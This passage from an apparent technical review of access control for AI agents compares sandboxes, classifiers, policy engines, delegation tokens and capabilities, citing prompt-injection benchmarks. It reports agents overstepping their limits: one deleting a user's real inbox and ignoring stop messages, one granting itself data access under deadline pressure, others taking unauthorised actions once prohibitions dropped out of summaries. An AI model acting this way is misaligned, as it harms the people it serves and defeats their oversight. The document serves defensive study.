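A more reliable approach is to limit what a command can affect, however the model writes it. Claude Code's sandbox uses the operating system to restrict which files and network addresses a command can reach. These limits also apply to any program the command starts. If the sandbox makes the company's records read-only, neither "rm" nor a Python script can delete them. The drawback is that someone has to configure each new capability. The operating system also can't distinguish a payment to supplier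 4 from one to supplier 9 if both are messages to the same bank, so payments still need rules about arguments.

The auto mode classifier also tries to estimate what an action would actually do. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, including any script the agent has written. In Anthropic's tests, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user authorised. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, it identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. A classifier can catch actions that the rule writers didn't anticipate, but it isn't guaranteed to catch any particular one.

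The simplest solution for the invoice assistant is not to install a shell. Each of its four tools does one kind of thing, and their arguments identify the invoice, address, supplier, amount or record, so rules about arguments are enough to specify what the company allows.

### How well Progent worked

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo and ASB, two benchmarks in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads. AgentDojo covers banking, Slack messages, travel and office work, and ASB has ten other scenarios. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded:

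| Benchmark and agent's model | Without Progent | With Progent |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| ASB, GPT-4o | 70.3% | 3.9% |
| AgentDojo, Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.8% | 0.5% |
| AgentDojo, Meta-SecAlign-70B | 4.8% | 0.3% |

Agents running GPT-4o completed about as many of their users' tasks with Progent as without it. Agents running some other models completed slightly fewer with Progent when there was no attack. Progent also reduced the share of attacks that succeeded to around 1% in agents built with LangChain and OpenAI's Agents SDK, two common toolkits.

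In these tests, the AI model GPT-4o wrote most of the policies from the users' requests and revised them as the agent worked. For AgentDojo, the researchers also wrote generic rules that allowed harmless read-only tools. They wrote no rules for the main ASB test, where most of the failures involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. When the researchers wrote the ASB rules themselves, using their knowledge of the tools, no attack succeeded.

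Each time the model revises a policy, a solver, which is a program that reasons about logical formulas, compares the new policy with the old one. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, a revision *P*′ takes effect automatically only if

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

which means that the new policy allows nothing that the old one didn't. Any other revision needs approval, even one that replaces permission to pay supplier 3 with permission to pay supplier 4. Only 6% of the revisions on AgentDojo needed approval.

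The attacker therefore can't trick the model into widening the policy unless somebody approves the change. But the results in the table come from tests that approved every revision automatically, to imitate a careless user. The solver's check blocked nothing in those tests, so the low rates reflect how well the model wrote the policies and don't measure what the check contributes. When the policy stayed fixed after the first request, 2.5% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, none did, but Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness who would reject any malicious address. Anthropic's experiment suggests that many real reviewers would be less careful, although they would have far fewer prompts to read.

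The gain also depends on the agent's model, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. In a 2026 comparison commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs used attacks developed against an earlier Claude model. With permission checks switched off, on average 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models and 19.03% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A policy engine therefore has much less left to block with Anthropic's models than with GPT-5.6 Sol.

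Like any allow-list, Progent can't stop an attack that uses only permitted calls. The researchers excluded two AgentDojo attacks of this kind, in which planted text leads an AI travel agent to choose one legitimate hotel over another.

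## Attaching conditions, duties and history to a permission

Like the company's allow-list and deny-list, Progent allows or blocks each call based on its name and arguments. But some harm comes only from a combination of calls. Suppose invoice 12 is confidential because it shows supplier 4's prices. The assistant is allowed to read invoice 12 and to email supplier 9, a competitor of supplier 4. If it does both, the email could reveal the prices, even though neither call breaks a rule.

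With 20 invoices and 10 suppliers, there are 200 ways to read one invoice and then email one supplier. In 20 of them the email goes to the supplier that sent the invoice, and in the other 180 it goes to a different supplier. Rules about single calls can't block all 180 without also blocking 18 of the 20 correct ones. If they permit emails to two suppliers, any invoice the assistant may read will be the wrong one for at least one of them. The assistant could therefore email only one supplier and read only that supplier's two invoices.

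### Policies on whole paths

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, propose that a policy should take account of everything the agent has done so far. They call this the agent's path, a sequence of steps that each have a type, an input and an output. A policy is a function

π(*A*, *P*, *s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

where *A* is the agent, *P* is its path so far, *s* is the step it proposes and Σ is a shared record of what the organisation's other agents have done. The result is the probability that the step would violate the policy. The same inputs must always give the same result, so that an auditor can reproduce a decision.

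Ordinary access control is a special case that ignores the agent's path (*P*) and the shared record (Σ). The shared record matters if one agent reads invoice 12 and gives a summary to a second agent, which emails supplier 9, because the second agent's own path doesn't include the invoice.

In the paper's policy against leaks, data has a sensitivity level, and any attempt to send data outside scores the highest level the agent has seen divided by the maximum. If invoice 12 is at level 3 of 4, every later email to a supplier scores 0.75. The engine combines the scores of several policies as

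1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)(1 − π₃)…

and lets the step through, pauses it (for a person's approval, for example) or blocks it. Ten policies that each return 0.1 combine to about 0.65, and Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that the total can block an action that no single policy would. The formula also assumes that the policies are independent, which they won't be if several react to the same email.

The paper reports no experiments. It describes a product from Kyvvu, and all three authors are affiliated with the company. The product treats the scores as measures of severity because there isn't enough data to calibrate them as probabilities. The authors expect most policies to be yes-or-no rules about a few stored facts, such as whether someone has approved the action. Such rules are also easier for a company to test.

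### Prerequisites

A prerequisite makes a permission depend on something that has already happened. For example, the assistant may pay an invoice only after the finance head has approved it.

Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUIDE*, classified by hand the requirements in three policies from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers. They asked what a program would need to know to check each one:

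| Policy | The call's arguments | Earlier facts, in any order | Steps in a set order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 14 | 27 | 2 |
| Retail | 0 | 27 | 1 |
| Telecom | 1 | 22 | 27 |

Only 15 of the 121 requirements depend on a call's arguments alone. In the retail policy, an agent may cancel an order only if it is still pending and the customer has explicitly agreed. The call contains neither fact. An engine with access to the shop's records could look up the order's status, but it would have to find the customer's agreement in the conversation.

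A prerequisite should also specify which action it is for. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline policy under which an agent may change a reservation only if the customer has confirmed. The confirmation can occur anywhere earlier in the conversation and need not concern that reservation, so agreeing to one change counts as agreeing to every later one. The paper's rule for a coding agent is stricter, allowing it to publish code only if a security scan has run after the last of the edits being published.

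Agents can still finish their work when a prerequisite is enforced. In another of the paper's tests, agents had to get a supervisor's approval before querying a US government database of drug labels. They made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 runs without enforcement and none with it, because they asked for approval after being refused and then tried again. They reached the correct answer in all 15 runs either way.

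Refusals are less useful when a task's steps have a set order and many of them aren't tool calls. A telecom agent, for example, often has to tell a customer to change a setting, wait, and check the result. PolicyGuide turns the written policy into a graph of steps. Before the agent answers each customer message, a second AI model finds the first incomplete step and prompts the agent to do it. With GPT 5.4 used for both models, the share of telecom tasks completed correctly in all four attempts rose from 19% to 61%. A system that checked the conversation only when the agent tried to change data reached 20%. Averaged over the three policies, the share rose from 42% to 62%, although the small gain in retail was not statistically significant.

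PolicyGuide is better at guiding an agent than restraining one. It blocks the first unauthorised change after each customer message, but doesn't block the same change if the agent immediately tries again. The checker is also a model that can be wrong, and conversations took more than five times as long with PolicyGuide.

### Duties that arise from a permission

A permission can also create a duty for the agent to fulfil afterwards. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) presents AgenticRei, which was built to handle such duties. It uses Rei, an earlier policy language based on deontic logic, with four kinds of rule: permissions, prohibitions, obligations and *dispensations*, which release an agent from an obligation.

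AgenticRei handles a tool call, or a message to another agent, in three steps:

1. A program intercepts the call and reduces it to an agent, an action and a resource. It discards any credential whose issuer the policy doesn't trust.
2. The engine returns "permit", "prohibit" or "default-deny", with any obligations attached to the permission. An error or a timeout counts as default-deny.
3. If the answer is "permit", the call goes ahead, and the program adds the text of the obligations to the result that the model receives.

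In the main example, an agent may install software on a computer that the organisation manages, but must then notify the chief information security officer. AgenticRei reliably issues this duty, records it with a deadline, and raises an alarm if the deadline passes. It can't make the agent send the notice. The organisation can only monitor whether the agent does so, and Joshi and colleagues are still working out what should count as proof.

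In the export example, a permission overrides a prohibition. An organisation prohibits agents from exporting regulated data, but a second rule lets an agent export it with a credential from a compliance authority named in the policy. A priority rule ranks the permission above the prohibition. An agent with no credential, or with one from another issuer, is refused.

AgenticRei can also reason about classes of data. A policy prohibits agents from reading protected health information, and a separate description of the hospital's data classifies treatment plans as such. The engine infers that the prohibition covers treatment plans. If the hospital later adds genetic test results to the class, the prohibition covers those too, without any edit to the policy.

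The paper combines these features in an agent that makes payments. The agent must not make a high-value payment by itself, but a credential from the treasury permits one. The permission carries a duty to file a report with the US financial-crime authorities within 15 days, and a dispensation waives this duty if the other party is legally exempt. As printed, the permission's only condition is the treasury's approval, so a small payment with that approval would also create the duty to report, which is an easy mistake to make when several rules interact.

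A dispensation, or release from a duty, is a kind of permission. Let *a* stand for filing the report. The duty to file is O*a*, and a release from it means ¬O*a*. Under the textbook definition, this is the same as P¬*a*, permission not to file. Writing the dispensation as a rule makes this permission explicit, so it can be ranked against the duty as an exception.

In preliminary measurements on one host, AgenticRei took under 10 milliseconds per decision, mostly for communication between programs. The prototype only simulates credential checks. It compares the issuer's name with the trusted names but doesn't verify a cryptographic signature, so a forged credential with the right name would presumably pass. The authors are still connecting AgenticRei to production agent systems, and they don't test whether agents complete more tasks or cause less harm with it.

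### Whether existing engines can do the same

XACML can return obligations with its decisions, but it addresses them to the enforcement point rather than the agent, and it doesn't track whether anyone fulfils them. Joshi and colleagues claim that XACML, Cedar and Rego, another policy language, cover only permissions and prohibitions. Their own discussion of related work shows that this claim is too strong for XACML.

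It is often better to assign a duty to the enforcement point than to the agent. The program that allows an installation can also notify the security officer, whereas a model that receives the duty as text may fail to act on it or may follow other instructions instead. A duty needs to go to the agent only if it takes judgement, such as explaining why the software was necessary.

The export rules don't need a new language either. Cedar could forbid exporting regulated data *unless* the agent has a credential from the named authority, and permit the export if it does. This gives the same answers as a separate priority rule, but a priority rule lets the author add the exception without editing the ban.

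A Cedar rule can cover a class of data by referring to a group, as TinyTodo's rule refers to its admin team. AgenticRei's advantage is that its engine works out which kinds of data belong to the class. But somebody still has to declare that genetic test results are health information. Otherwise the prohibition won't cover them, just as it wouldn't if it relied on an outdated list.

Rei therefore adds less to what an engine can decide than the paper suggests. Its clearer benefits are that duties have deadlines, exceptions and waivers are separate rules, and an auditor can see which rule prevailed.

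### Single-use permissions and budgets

In the logics described so far, using a permission does not change it. The assistant can therefore keep making small permitted payments until they add up to a large one that the company would have refused.

A *single-use permission* ends once the agent has used it. The τ²-bench retail policy lets an agent exchange the items in an order only once. Because a forgotten item can't be added later, the policy also requires the agent to remind the customer to list every item they want to exchange beforehand. Anyone who writes a single-use permission should consider adding a similar prerequisite.

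A *budget* limits the total instead of the number of uses. The company could let the assistant pay suppliers 1 to 8 in bands 1 and 2 as long as the day's payments total no more than 1,000 euros. A budget can also be renewable. In the coding example from Palumbo and colleagues, the agent may keep editing until its unscanned changes exceed 1,000 lines. It then has to run a scan, and if the code passes, the count starts again.

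The engine needs a rule for when a payment counts towards the budget. Suppose the assistant has spent 600 of its 1,000 euros, and two copies of it each request a payment of 300. If the engine counts only completed payments, it checks each request against a total of 600 and allows both, which brings the total to 1,200. If it permanently counts every approved payment, one that fails at the bank still reduces the remaining budget. The safest method is to reserve the amount on approval and release it if the payment fails. The product that Kaptein and colleagues describe can have a similar problem with information barriers, because its shared record may lag slightly when many agents act at once.

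### Limits on sequences

The company could stop the leak to supplier 9 by prohibiting the assistant from emailing a supplier after it has read another supplier's invoice. Palumbo and colleagues enforce such rules with a system called FORGE (originally PCAS). FORGE records messages, tool calls and results as points in an *event graph*, with an arrow from one event to another if the second may depend on the first. When the agent proposes an action, FORGE follows the arrows backwards to find everything that could have influenced it.

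A graph is more precise than a chronological list of events. If two agents work in parallel, one may read invoice 12 just before the other emails supplier 9. On a list, these events look like the forbidden sequence, but in the graph an arrow connects them only if information passed from one agent to the other.

The rules are in Datalog, a simple logical language in which ":-" means "if" and a comma means "and". The company's rule could look like this:

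```
Deny(a) :- EmailTo(a, s), DependsOn(a, e), InvoiceFrom(e, t), s != t.
```

The rule denies an email to one supplier if the email depends on the assistant having read an invoice from a different supplier. FORGE resolves conflicts between rules as Cedar does, and it uses a default if no rule applies.

This rule also blocks harmless emails, because FORGE can't detect which parts of a conversation the model used and so treats its output as depending on all of them. Once the assistant has read an invoice from supplier 4, it can email only supplier 4. Once it has also read one from supplier 5, it can't email any supplier, even about a delivery date. The company could avoid this by starting a separate conversation for each supplier.

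Palumbo and colleagues tested a similar rule on an agent that ran GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025. The agent received a planted instruction to email secret merger plans to an outsider. When its only safeguard was a written instruction not to leak data, the agent sent the plans in all five trials. FORGE prevented this in all five trials under each of three configurations, and the agent still completed its legitimate task.

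A larger test used the AgentDojo benchmark with GPT-4o. The agents also had a simple defence that repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results:

| Protection | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated request only | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| With a filter on tools | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| With FORGE, information-flow policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |
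| With FORGE, provenance policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |

The information-flow policy, from a system called FIDES, blocks consequential actions once the conversation contains untrusted text. The provenance policy checks whether the user asked for the particular action and where its target came from, so the agent can still act after reading something untrusted. The agent completed almost twice as many tasks with the provenance policy as with the information-flow policy, with nearly as much protection. But when there was no attack, it completed about a quarter fewer than it did without FORGE. Progent reduced the number of tasks GPT-4o agents completed only slightly on the same benchmark, though in a different set-up. Rules about history are worth the lost tasks when a harmful combination is likely, and less so when a rule on a single argument would stop the same attack.

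On τ²-bench, where the rules were business policies rather than defences against attackers, FORGE raised the average success rate from 74.7% to 81.5% for airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% for retail tasks. One of the three models, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, did slightly worse on airline tasks with FORGE. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) reports a larger effect for PCAS, which raised policy compliance from 48% to 93%, with no violations in the monitored runs. Since there were no violations, the 93% presumably also reflects something else, such as whether the agent finished the task.

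FORGE's guarantee holds only if every relevant action passes through it and its record of events is accurate. FORGE also has no built-in notion of time, so an author who wants a daily limit or a deadline has to write rules that compare timestamps.

### What prohibitions on sequences can replace

An engine enforces a rule by refusing the next call, so it can enforce only a rule that some particular call would break. Most of these additions meet that condition and can be rewritten as prohibitions on sequences:

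| Addition | Prohibition on sequences |
|---|---|
| Pay an invoice only after approval | No payment without an earlier approval of that invoice |
| Exchange an order's items once | No second exchange for the same order |
| Pay up to 1,000 euros a day | No payment that takes the day's total above 1,000 euros |
| Notify the security officer after installing software | None that guarantees the notice |

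The assistant's 100 requests make 10,000 sequences of two calls and a million of three, too many for anyone to list the prohibited ones. The author instead writes a rule that describes them, and the engine stores the few facts it needs to apply the rule, such as the day's total.

These prohibitions limit permissions but don't grant any. If the company dropped its allow-list and kept only "no payment without an earlier approval", the assistant could delete every record under default permit.

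The duty to notify is different because an agent that has installed the software but not sent the notice may still send it. If there is no deadline, no sequence of calls ever breaks the rule. If there is a deadline, the passing of time can break the rule, and the engine can't refuse that. In deontic logic, a duty to notify is equivalent to a prohibition on failing to notify, but the engine can't block the failure because it isn't a request.

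Kang and colleagues prove a more general result about perfect checkers. They call an unfinished sequence valid if the agent could still complete it in a way that follows the policy. A perfect checker can keep every sequence valid if and only if it is consulted before each agent action that could be the first to make a sequence invalid. A checker that monitors only tool calls therefore can't prevent a mistake in what the agent tells a customer. Even a checker that monitors everything can't guarantee that the agent fulfills a duty, because the sequence is still valid if the agent installs the software and then stops for good.

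A company that needs the notice has three ways to get it. It can reverse the order, so that the agent may install software only after sending the notice. That doesn't work for a duty to check the result, such as the telecom policy's requirement to verify that a bill is marked as paid, because the result doesn't exist yet. The company can also refuse all the agent's other calls until the agent sends the notice, but this has an effect only if the agent still has work to do. Or the enforcement point can send the notice itself.

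If the company makes the notice a prerequisite, a dispensation for urgent security patches becomes an exception to a prohibition: nothing may be installed without an earlier notice, except urgent patches. If the notice remains a duty to fulfil later, the dispensation has to remain a separate permission or an exception written into the duty, because the duty doesn't prohibit any calls that the dispensation could then allow.

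## Passing permissions to an agent and onward

An assistant that gives part of its work to another agent has to give that agent some permissions too. Permission to do something doesn't automatically include permission to let others do it. In *AgentCap*, for example, an agent can delegate only under a rule that names its own type and the type of the agent receiving the permission. The rule also limits the length of the chain of delegation.

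### Who can give a permission

In 1913 the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld gave these ideas separate names. A person has a *privilege* to do something if they have no duty to refrain from it. A *power* is the ability to change what people must or may do. The invoice assistant has a privilege to email supplier 9, and the administrator who wrote that permission used a power. Either can exist without the other. For example, a personnel manager who assigns roles can give a clerk permission to pay invoices even if the manager isn't allowed to pay them.

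For Hohfeld, people always owe their duties to someone, so one person's permission doesn't remove duties owed to others. Suppose the company lets the assistant collect price lists from supplier 9's website, whose terms ban automated visitors. The company can make the supplier's consent a prerequisite in its policy, but it can't give that consent or waive the objection on the supplier's behalf. South, Marro and colleagues (2025) note in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* that many sites block bots by program name, and suggest that a site could instead admit agents that prove they act for a verified person.

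### How much a delegate receives

Suppose the assistant asks a sub-agent to summarise this month's invoices. The usual rule is that a delegate receives no more than the delegator holds. If *C*₁ is the first agent's set of permissions, *C*₂ the set it passes on, and so on down the chain, then

*C*ₖ ⊆ … ⊆ *C*₂ ⊆ *C*₁

*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) proves by induction that passing permissions along a chain of any length cannot enlarge the set of permissions, since no single link can enlarge it.

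The rule sets only a maximum, so the assistant could pass on all 46 of its permissions. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) calls this full delegation, as opposed to scoped delegation, which passes on a subset. The summary needs only the 20 read permissions. If an invoice contains planted instructions, a sub-agent with only those 20 can at worst write a misleading summary, while one with all 46 can also send emails and make payments.

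Sub-agents can each stay within a limit and still exceed it together. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that is authorised to buy one item and lets two sub-agents buy one each. Both stay within their limits, but the user ends up with two items. The sub-agents need to draw on one shared count, as with a budget. Retries can also break the limit, because after a timeout an agent may plan the purchase again with another tool or different arguments, and the shop won't recognise it as the same order.

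When an agent acts for a user, it should do only what both of them are permitted to do. Suppose Ana, a clerk, may read all 20 invoices and email all 20 addresses but may not pay anyone. If *A* is the assistant's set of 46 permissions and *U* is Ana's set of 40, then what the assistant does at her request should stay within *A* ∩ *U*, which contains 20 reads and 10 emails. An engine that checked only the assistant's permissions would let Ana make 16 payments through the assistant that she can't make herself. An engine that checked only Ana's would let the assistant email 10 addresses that the company has not permitted it to use. Michael Scott, the security chief of the software company Immuta, similarly argues in Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months* that an agent shouldn't inherit everything its user can access, because it may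 find uses for that access that nobody anticipated.

### When a rule gets lost on the way

Permissions and prohibitions differ most when a rule fails to arrive. Suppose the assistant passes its whole policy to a sub-agent and one line goes missing:

| Missing line | Requests the sub-agent can make |
|---|---|
| None | 46 |
| Allow: read invoices 1–20 | 26 |
| Allow: email addresses 1–10 | 36 |
| Allow: pay suppliers 1–8 in bands 1–2 | 30 |
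| Refuse: email addresses 11–20 | 56 |
| Refuse: pay suppliers 9–10 in any band | 56 |
| Refuse: pay suppliers 1–8 in bands 3–5 | 70 |
| Refuse: delete records 1–10 | 56 |

If the allow-list loses a set *L* of permissions, the sub-agent is left with the permitted actions *A* \ *L*, which is never larger than *A*, whereas losing a set *L* of prohibitions from the deny-list leaves it with *A* ∪ *L*, which is never smaller. If every line is lost, the sub-agent can do nothing under the allow-list and all 100 actions under the deny-list.

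This result assumes that the default still applies to the sub-agent. If a sub-agent receives the allow-list without "Refuse everything else", and its engine permits by default, it can also make all 100 requests. The default should therefore be set in the receiving engine, not passed along with the rules.

A permission can also lose a condition instead of disappearing. If "pay suppliers 1–8 in bands 1–2" arrives as "pay suppliers 1–8", the sub-agent can make 40 payments instead of 16, for a total of 70 allowed requests, just as if the deny-list had lost its line about bands 3 to 5. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a user who permits an agent to send one particular summary to Alice. The policy records this correctly, but the system then issues a credential for sending mail in general. The mail service would accept that credential as valid and deliver anything to anyone. Losing a whole permission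 is therefore safe, but losing a restriction is dangerous, whether the author wrote it as a prohibition or as a condition.

Restrictions written in ordinary language are especially easy to lose. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so during a long task the program that runs it may replace the earlier conversation with a summary, which engineers call *compaction*. Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked an agent to suggest which emails to delete and to do nothing until she told it to. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent had worked for weeks on a test inbox but deleted her real one. In a post quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, Yue explains that the real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, which lost her instruction. The agent also kept going despite several messages telling it to stop, so it might have deleted the inbox even if the instruction had been kept.

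The incident prompted a small experiment in *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026). An agent running the open model gpt-oss-120b received nearly the same task and instruction in 100 sessions. After compaction, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them, and in 28 of those 30 the instruction was missing from the summary.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examines real sessions between programmers and coding agents. Summaries of these sessions dropped about 6% of the instructions on what to build but 37% of those on what the agent must not do or touch. They dropped instructions on how to work almost as often (36%), so prohibitions may not be lost because they are negative. An agent can work out what it was building from the files it has written, but those files don't contain the user's rules of conduct. The losses also accumulate,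 because each summary draws on the last. In a separate test with three rules against cheating, the first summary omitted about one rule on average and the tenth about two, although the prompt asked for constraints to be kept.

*The Missing Boundary* (2026), by Ying, Wu and colleagues, examines what agents do after such a loss. The researchers gave agents legitimate tasks, such as preparing a customer refund, with a safe way to finish and an unauthorised action within reach. Agents took an unauthorised action in 62% of 250 runs when the prohibitions were removed from their context, and in none when the prohibitions were restored. On the four tasks with the highest rates, agents committed violations in 87% of runs when given a summary that omitted the prohibitions, but in none when the summary kept them.

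Those zeros make reminders look more reliable than they are. In another part of the same study, agents that still had their prohibitions took an unauthorised action 9% of the time when one was available. The rate was necessarily zero when no such action could be executed.

None of these experiments removed permissions for comparison, so the claim that losing a permission is safer rests on the reasoning that it shrinks the set of allowed actions. The claim also depends on an engine that refuses any action no rule permits. In the study by Ying and colleagues, the prohibitions existed only in the text the model read, and the simulated environment carried out any call to an available tool, which amounts to default permit. A company can avoid this by keeping its prohibitions in an engine that checks every agent's calls, where no summary can remove them. For rules that only a model can interpret,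 *Governance Decay* (2026) proposes "constraint pinning", which keeps them in the model's context through each compaction.

### When a needed permission goes missing

A sub-agent with fewer permissions can make fewer requests, but the outcome may still be worse. Suppose a sub-agent has permission to pay an invoice and then mark it as paid, but loses the second permission after making the payment. The next day, another agent sees that the invoice is still marked as unpaid and pays it again. Both payments were permitted, but the company would have been better off if the sub-agent had kept both permissions or never had either.

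The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, addresses this kind of loss. An agent may start with permission to read files and discover halfway through a task that it also needs to write one. If it requested a new token for writing alone, it could lose the ability to read. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) therefore calls for the agent's software to request both the old permissions and the new one. This protects the task but somewhat weakens least privilege, because an agent that needs to write for one minute may keep that permission long afterwards.

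An agent that lacks a permission can also try to get around the restriction. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a test of an assistant meant to file requests for access to company data. When a tester mentioned that the owner was away and the deadline was tomorrow, the assistant skipped the request and tried to grant the access itself. Vivek Vuppala, who wrote the article, recommends that the application refuse such a call, whatever prompted it. Access then remains unchanged, and the assistant can tell the user that the request is waiting for approval.

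Withdrawing a permission on purpose raises a harder problem if a request is already under way. Zhou and Zhang consider a purchase that times out just before the user withdraws permission. The withdrawal blocks a second attempt, but the first may have succeeded, so the system has to treat the item as possibly bought until the shop answers.

These cases weaken the argument for permissions but don't overturn it, because a lost permission never makes a new action possible and usually causes a refusal that someone can notice. The danger is that the sub-agent stops halfway through a task, so before the first step that changes anything, the engine should check that the sub-agent has permission for all the remaining steps and for undoing any it completes.

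### The confused deputy

Even if every rule is passed on intact, an agent can use one party's authority for another party's purposes. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells a "nearly true" story about a compiler, a program that translates other programs into a form the computer can run. Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time, gave its compiler permission to write in the directory where the compiler kept usage statistics. That directory also contained Tymshare's billing records. The compiler wrote debugging output to any file the user named, and one user named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the compiler overwrote the records.

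Limiting the compiler to what both it and the user could do would have saved the billing records, but it would also have stopped the compiler from recording statistics, since users couldn't change those either. The compiler needed its own authority for the statistics and the user's authority for the debugging output, and it had no way to indicate which it was using. *A* ∩ *U* is therefore the right limit for what an agent does at a user's request, but not for work it does for the company, such as writing to a log that the user can't edit. Tymshare added a command for switching between the compiler's two authorities, but some programs needed more than two.

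Hardy's answer was the *capability*, an unforgeable token that identifies a resource and authorises its holder to use it. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) traces the idea back to Dennis and Van Horn. A user who wanted debugging output would pass the compiler a capability for the output file. A user without a capability for the billing file would have none to pass, even if they knew the file's name. *The Confused Deputy*, a set of university lecture slides on the same problem, explains that Unix programs can use open files in this way. A program can't obtain an open file by guessing its number, and has to inherit it or receive it from another program.

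Capabilities would protect the payment agent whose proposed call an attacker had altered, because planted text can contain the attacker's account number but not a capability to pay that account. Capabilities don't help if the agent already holds every capability the attacker needs, as the assistant does if it may both read invoice 12 and email supplier 9.

### Why a capability can't prohibit

A capability system has to deny by default, and it forbids an action by not issuing a capability for it. A token stating that its holder must not email supplier 9 would not prevent the email, because an agent could leave the token out of its request.

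Tokens can still contain restrictions. A delegation token in *SentinelAgent* (2026) lists permitted actions and, separately, policy constraints. But a restriction limits only the token that contains it. If the assistant has one token for emailing suppliers 1–10 except supplier 9, and another for emailing suppliers 6–10, it can email supplier 9 with the second token. If a ban must hold no matter which tokens an agent collects, the service that receives the request has to enforce it.

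Signatures can prevent a restriction from getting lost in transit. *CAPMAS* (2026), a design for systems of several agents, uses tokens called Macaroons, which a holder can narrow without contacting the issuer. The issuer signs the original token with a secret key. Adding a restriction *r*ᵢ replaces the old signature with a new one:

*s*ᵢ = HMAC(*s*ᵢ₋₁, *r*ᵢ)

The HMAC function is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The service has the secret key, so it can recompute the whole series of signatures. To remove a restriction and keep the token valid, a sub-agent would need the signature from before that restriction, which it never received. If the sub-agent drops the restriction anyway, the service rejects the token. A sub-agent that loses a restriction by mistake therefore loses the whole permission, which reduces its authority.

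The computer scientist Mark Miller distinguishes a holder's permissions from its *authority*, by which he means all the effects it can cause, including through others. Suppose supplier 3 runs the company's archive and deletes records whenever someone at the company asks by email. The assistant has no permission to delete a record, but it may email supplier 3, so it has the authority to get all 10 deleted. Checking that a delegate's permissions are a subset of the delegator's doesn't reveal this. It takes a separate analysis to find out what a set of permissions makes possible, or whether a right can ever leak to someone who shouldn't have it.

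### What the standards can state

Many online services rely on OAuth, a standard with which a user lets one service act on their account at another. OAuth and the standards and proposals built on it differ in how precisely they can describe a permitted action:

| Standard or proposal | Can state | Can't state |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth scopes | Named permissions, such as "files:read" | Limits on arguments, unless the service defines a name for each one |
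| Token exchange (RFC 8693) | Which agent is acting for which user | More about the permitted actions than scopes do |
| Rich authorisation requests (RFC 9396) | A particular action on a particular resource, with limits | Any detail that the service hasn't defined |
| MCP authorisation | The scopes an operation needs, and which server may accept a token | Limits on arguments, except through scope names |
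| South and colleagues' delegation token | The user, the agent, the limits on its task and an expiry date | An open-ended task in terms that a program can check reliably |

None of the three OAuth standards has a general way to state a prohibition. A scope called "payments:write" would normally cover all 50 of the assistant's possible payments, but the company permits only 16. The service could define a scope for each permitted payment, but the company would then need 16 scopes, and it can't add them to a bank's system itself.

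Token exchange lets an agent trade one token for another, which can have narrower scopes. The new token can record both the user and the agent, so the service can tell the agent's calls from the user's. *CAPMAS* objects that each exchange requires contacting the system that issues tokens, which slows long chains of agents.

With a rich authorisation request, the company could describe all 16 payments at once, if the bank had defined suitable fields:

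```
{ "type": "supplier_payment", "actions": ["pay"],
  "suppliers": [1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8], "max_band": 2 }
```

Vuppala notes that the organisation has to decide what a user is entitled to delegate, and that the receiving system has to enforce that decision. Neither token exchange nor a rich authorisation request makes the decision.

MCP's authorisation rules are optional, and in the July 2026 revision they cover only tools that an agent reaches over the web. A program on the user's own computer takes its credentials from its environment, with whatever permissions those credentials carry. For web tools, each token is valid for one server, which must reject tokens meant for other servers and must not pass on the tokens it receives. This makes it harder to turn a server into a confused deputy. A server can require different scopes depending on a call's arguments, but any rule about suppliers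 or amounts still has to come from the server's own policy.

South and colleagues extend OAuth and OpenID Connect, a related standard for proving who a user is, with three linked tokens. One identifies the user and another identifies the agent. The user signs the third, which delegates authority and refers to the other two so that a service can check the whole relationship. South and colleagues recommend setting limits mainly by resource, since files and accounts are easy to list and tasks often aren't. The limits can include prohibitions as well as permissions, and a policy can send a person any request for a resource it doesn't mention.

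Other proposals put more into the token itself. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends that a capability specify the resource, the operation, any limits on values, an expiry date, the approval required and whether the holder may delegate it. It also calls for research on how to represent decisions that nobody may delegate. Surapani and colleagues find a common principle in several recent designs, that each step in a chain should narrow the permissions and leave a record, but they describe this as an intuition shared by a few early sources, not yet a consensus.

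## Deriving permissions from a request in ordinary language

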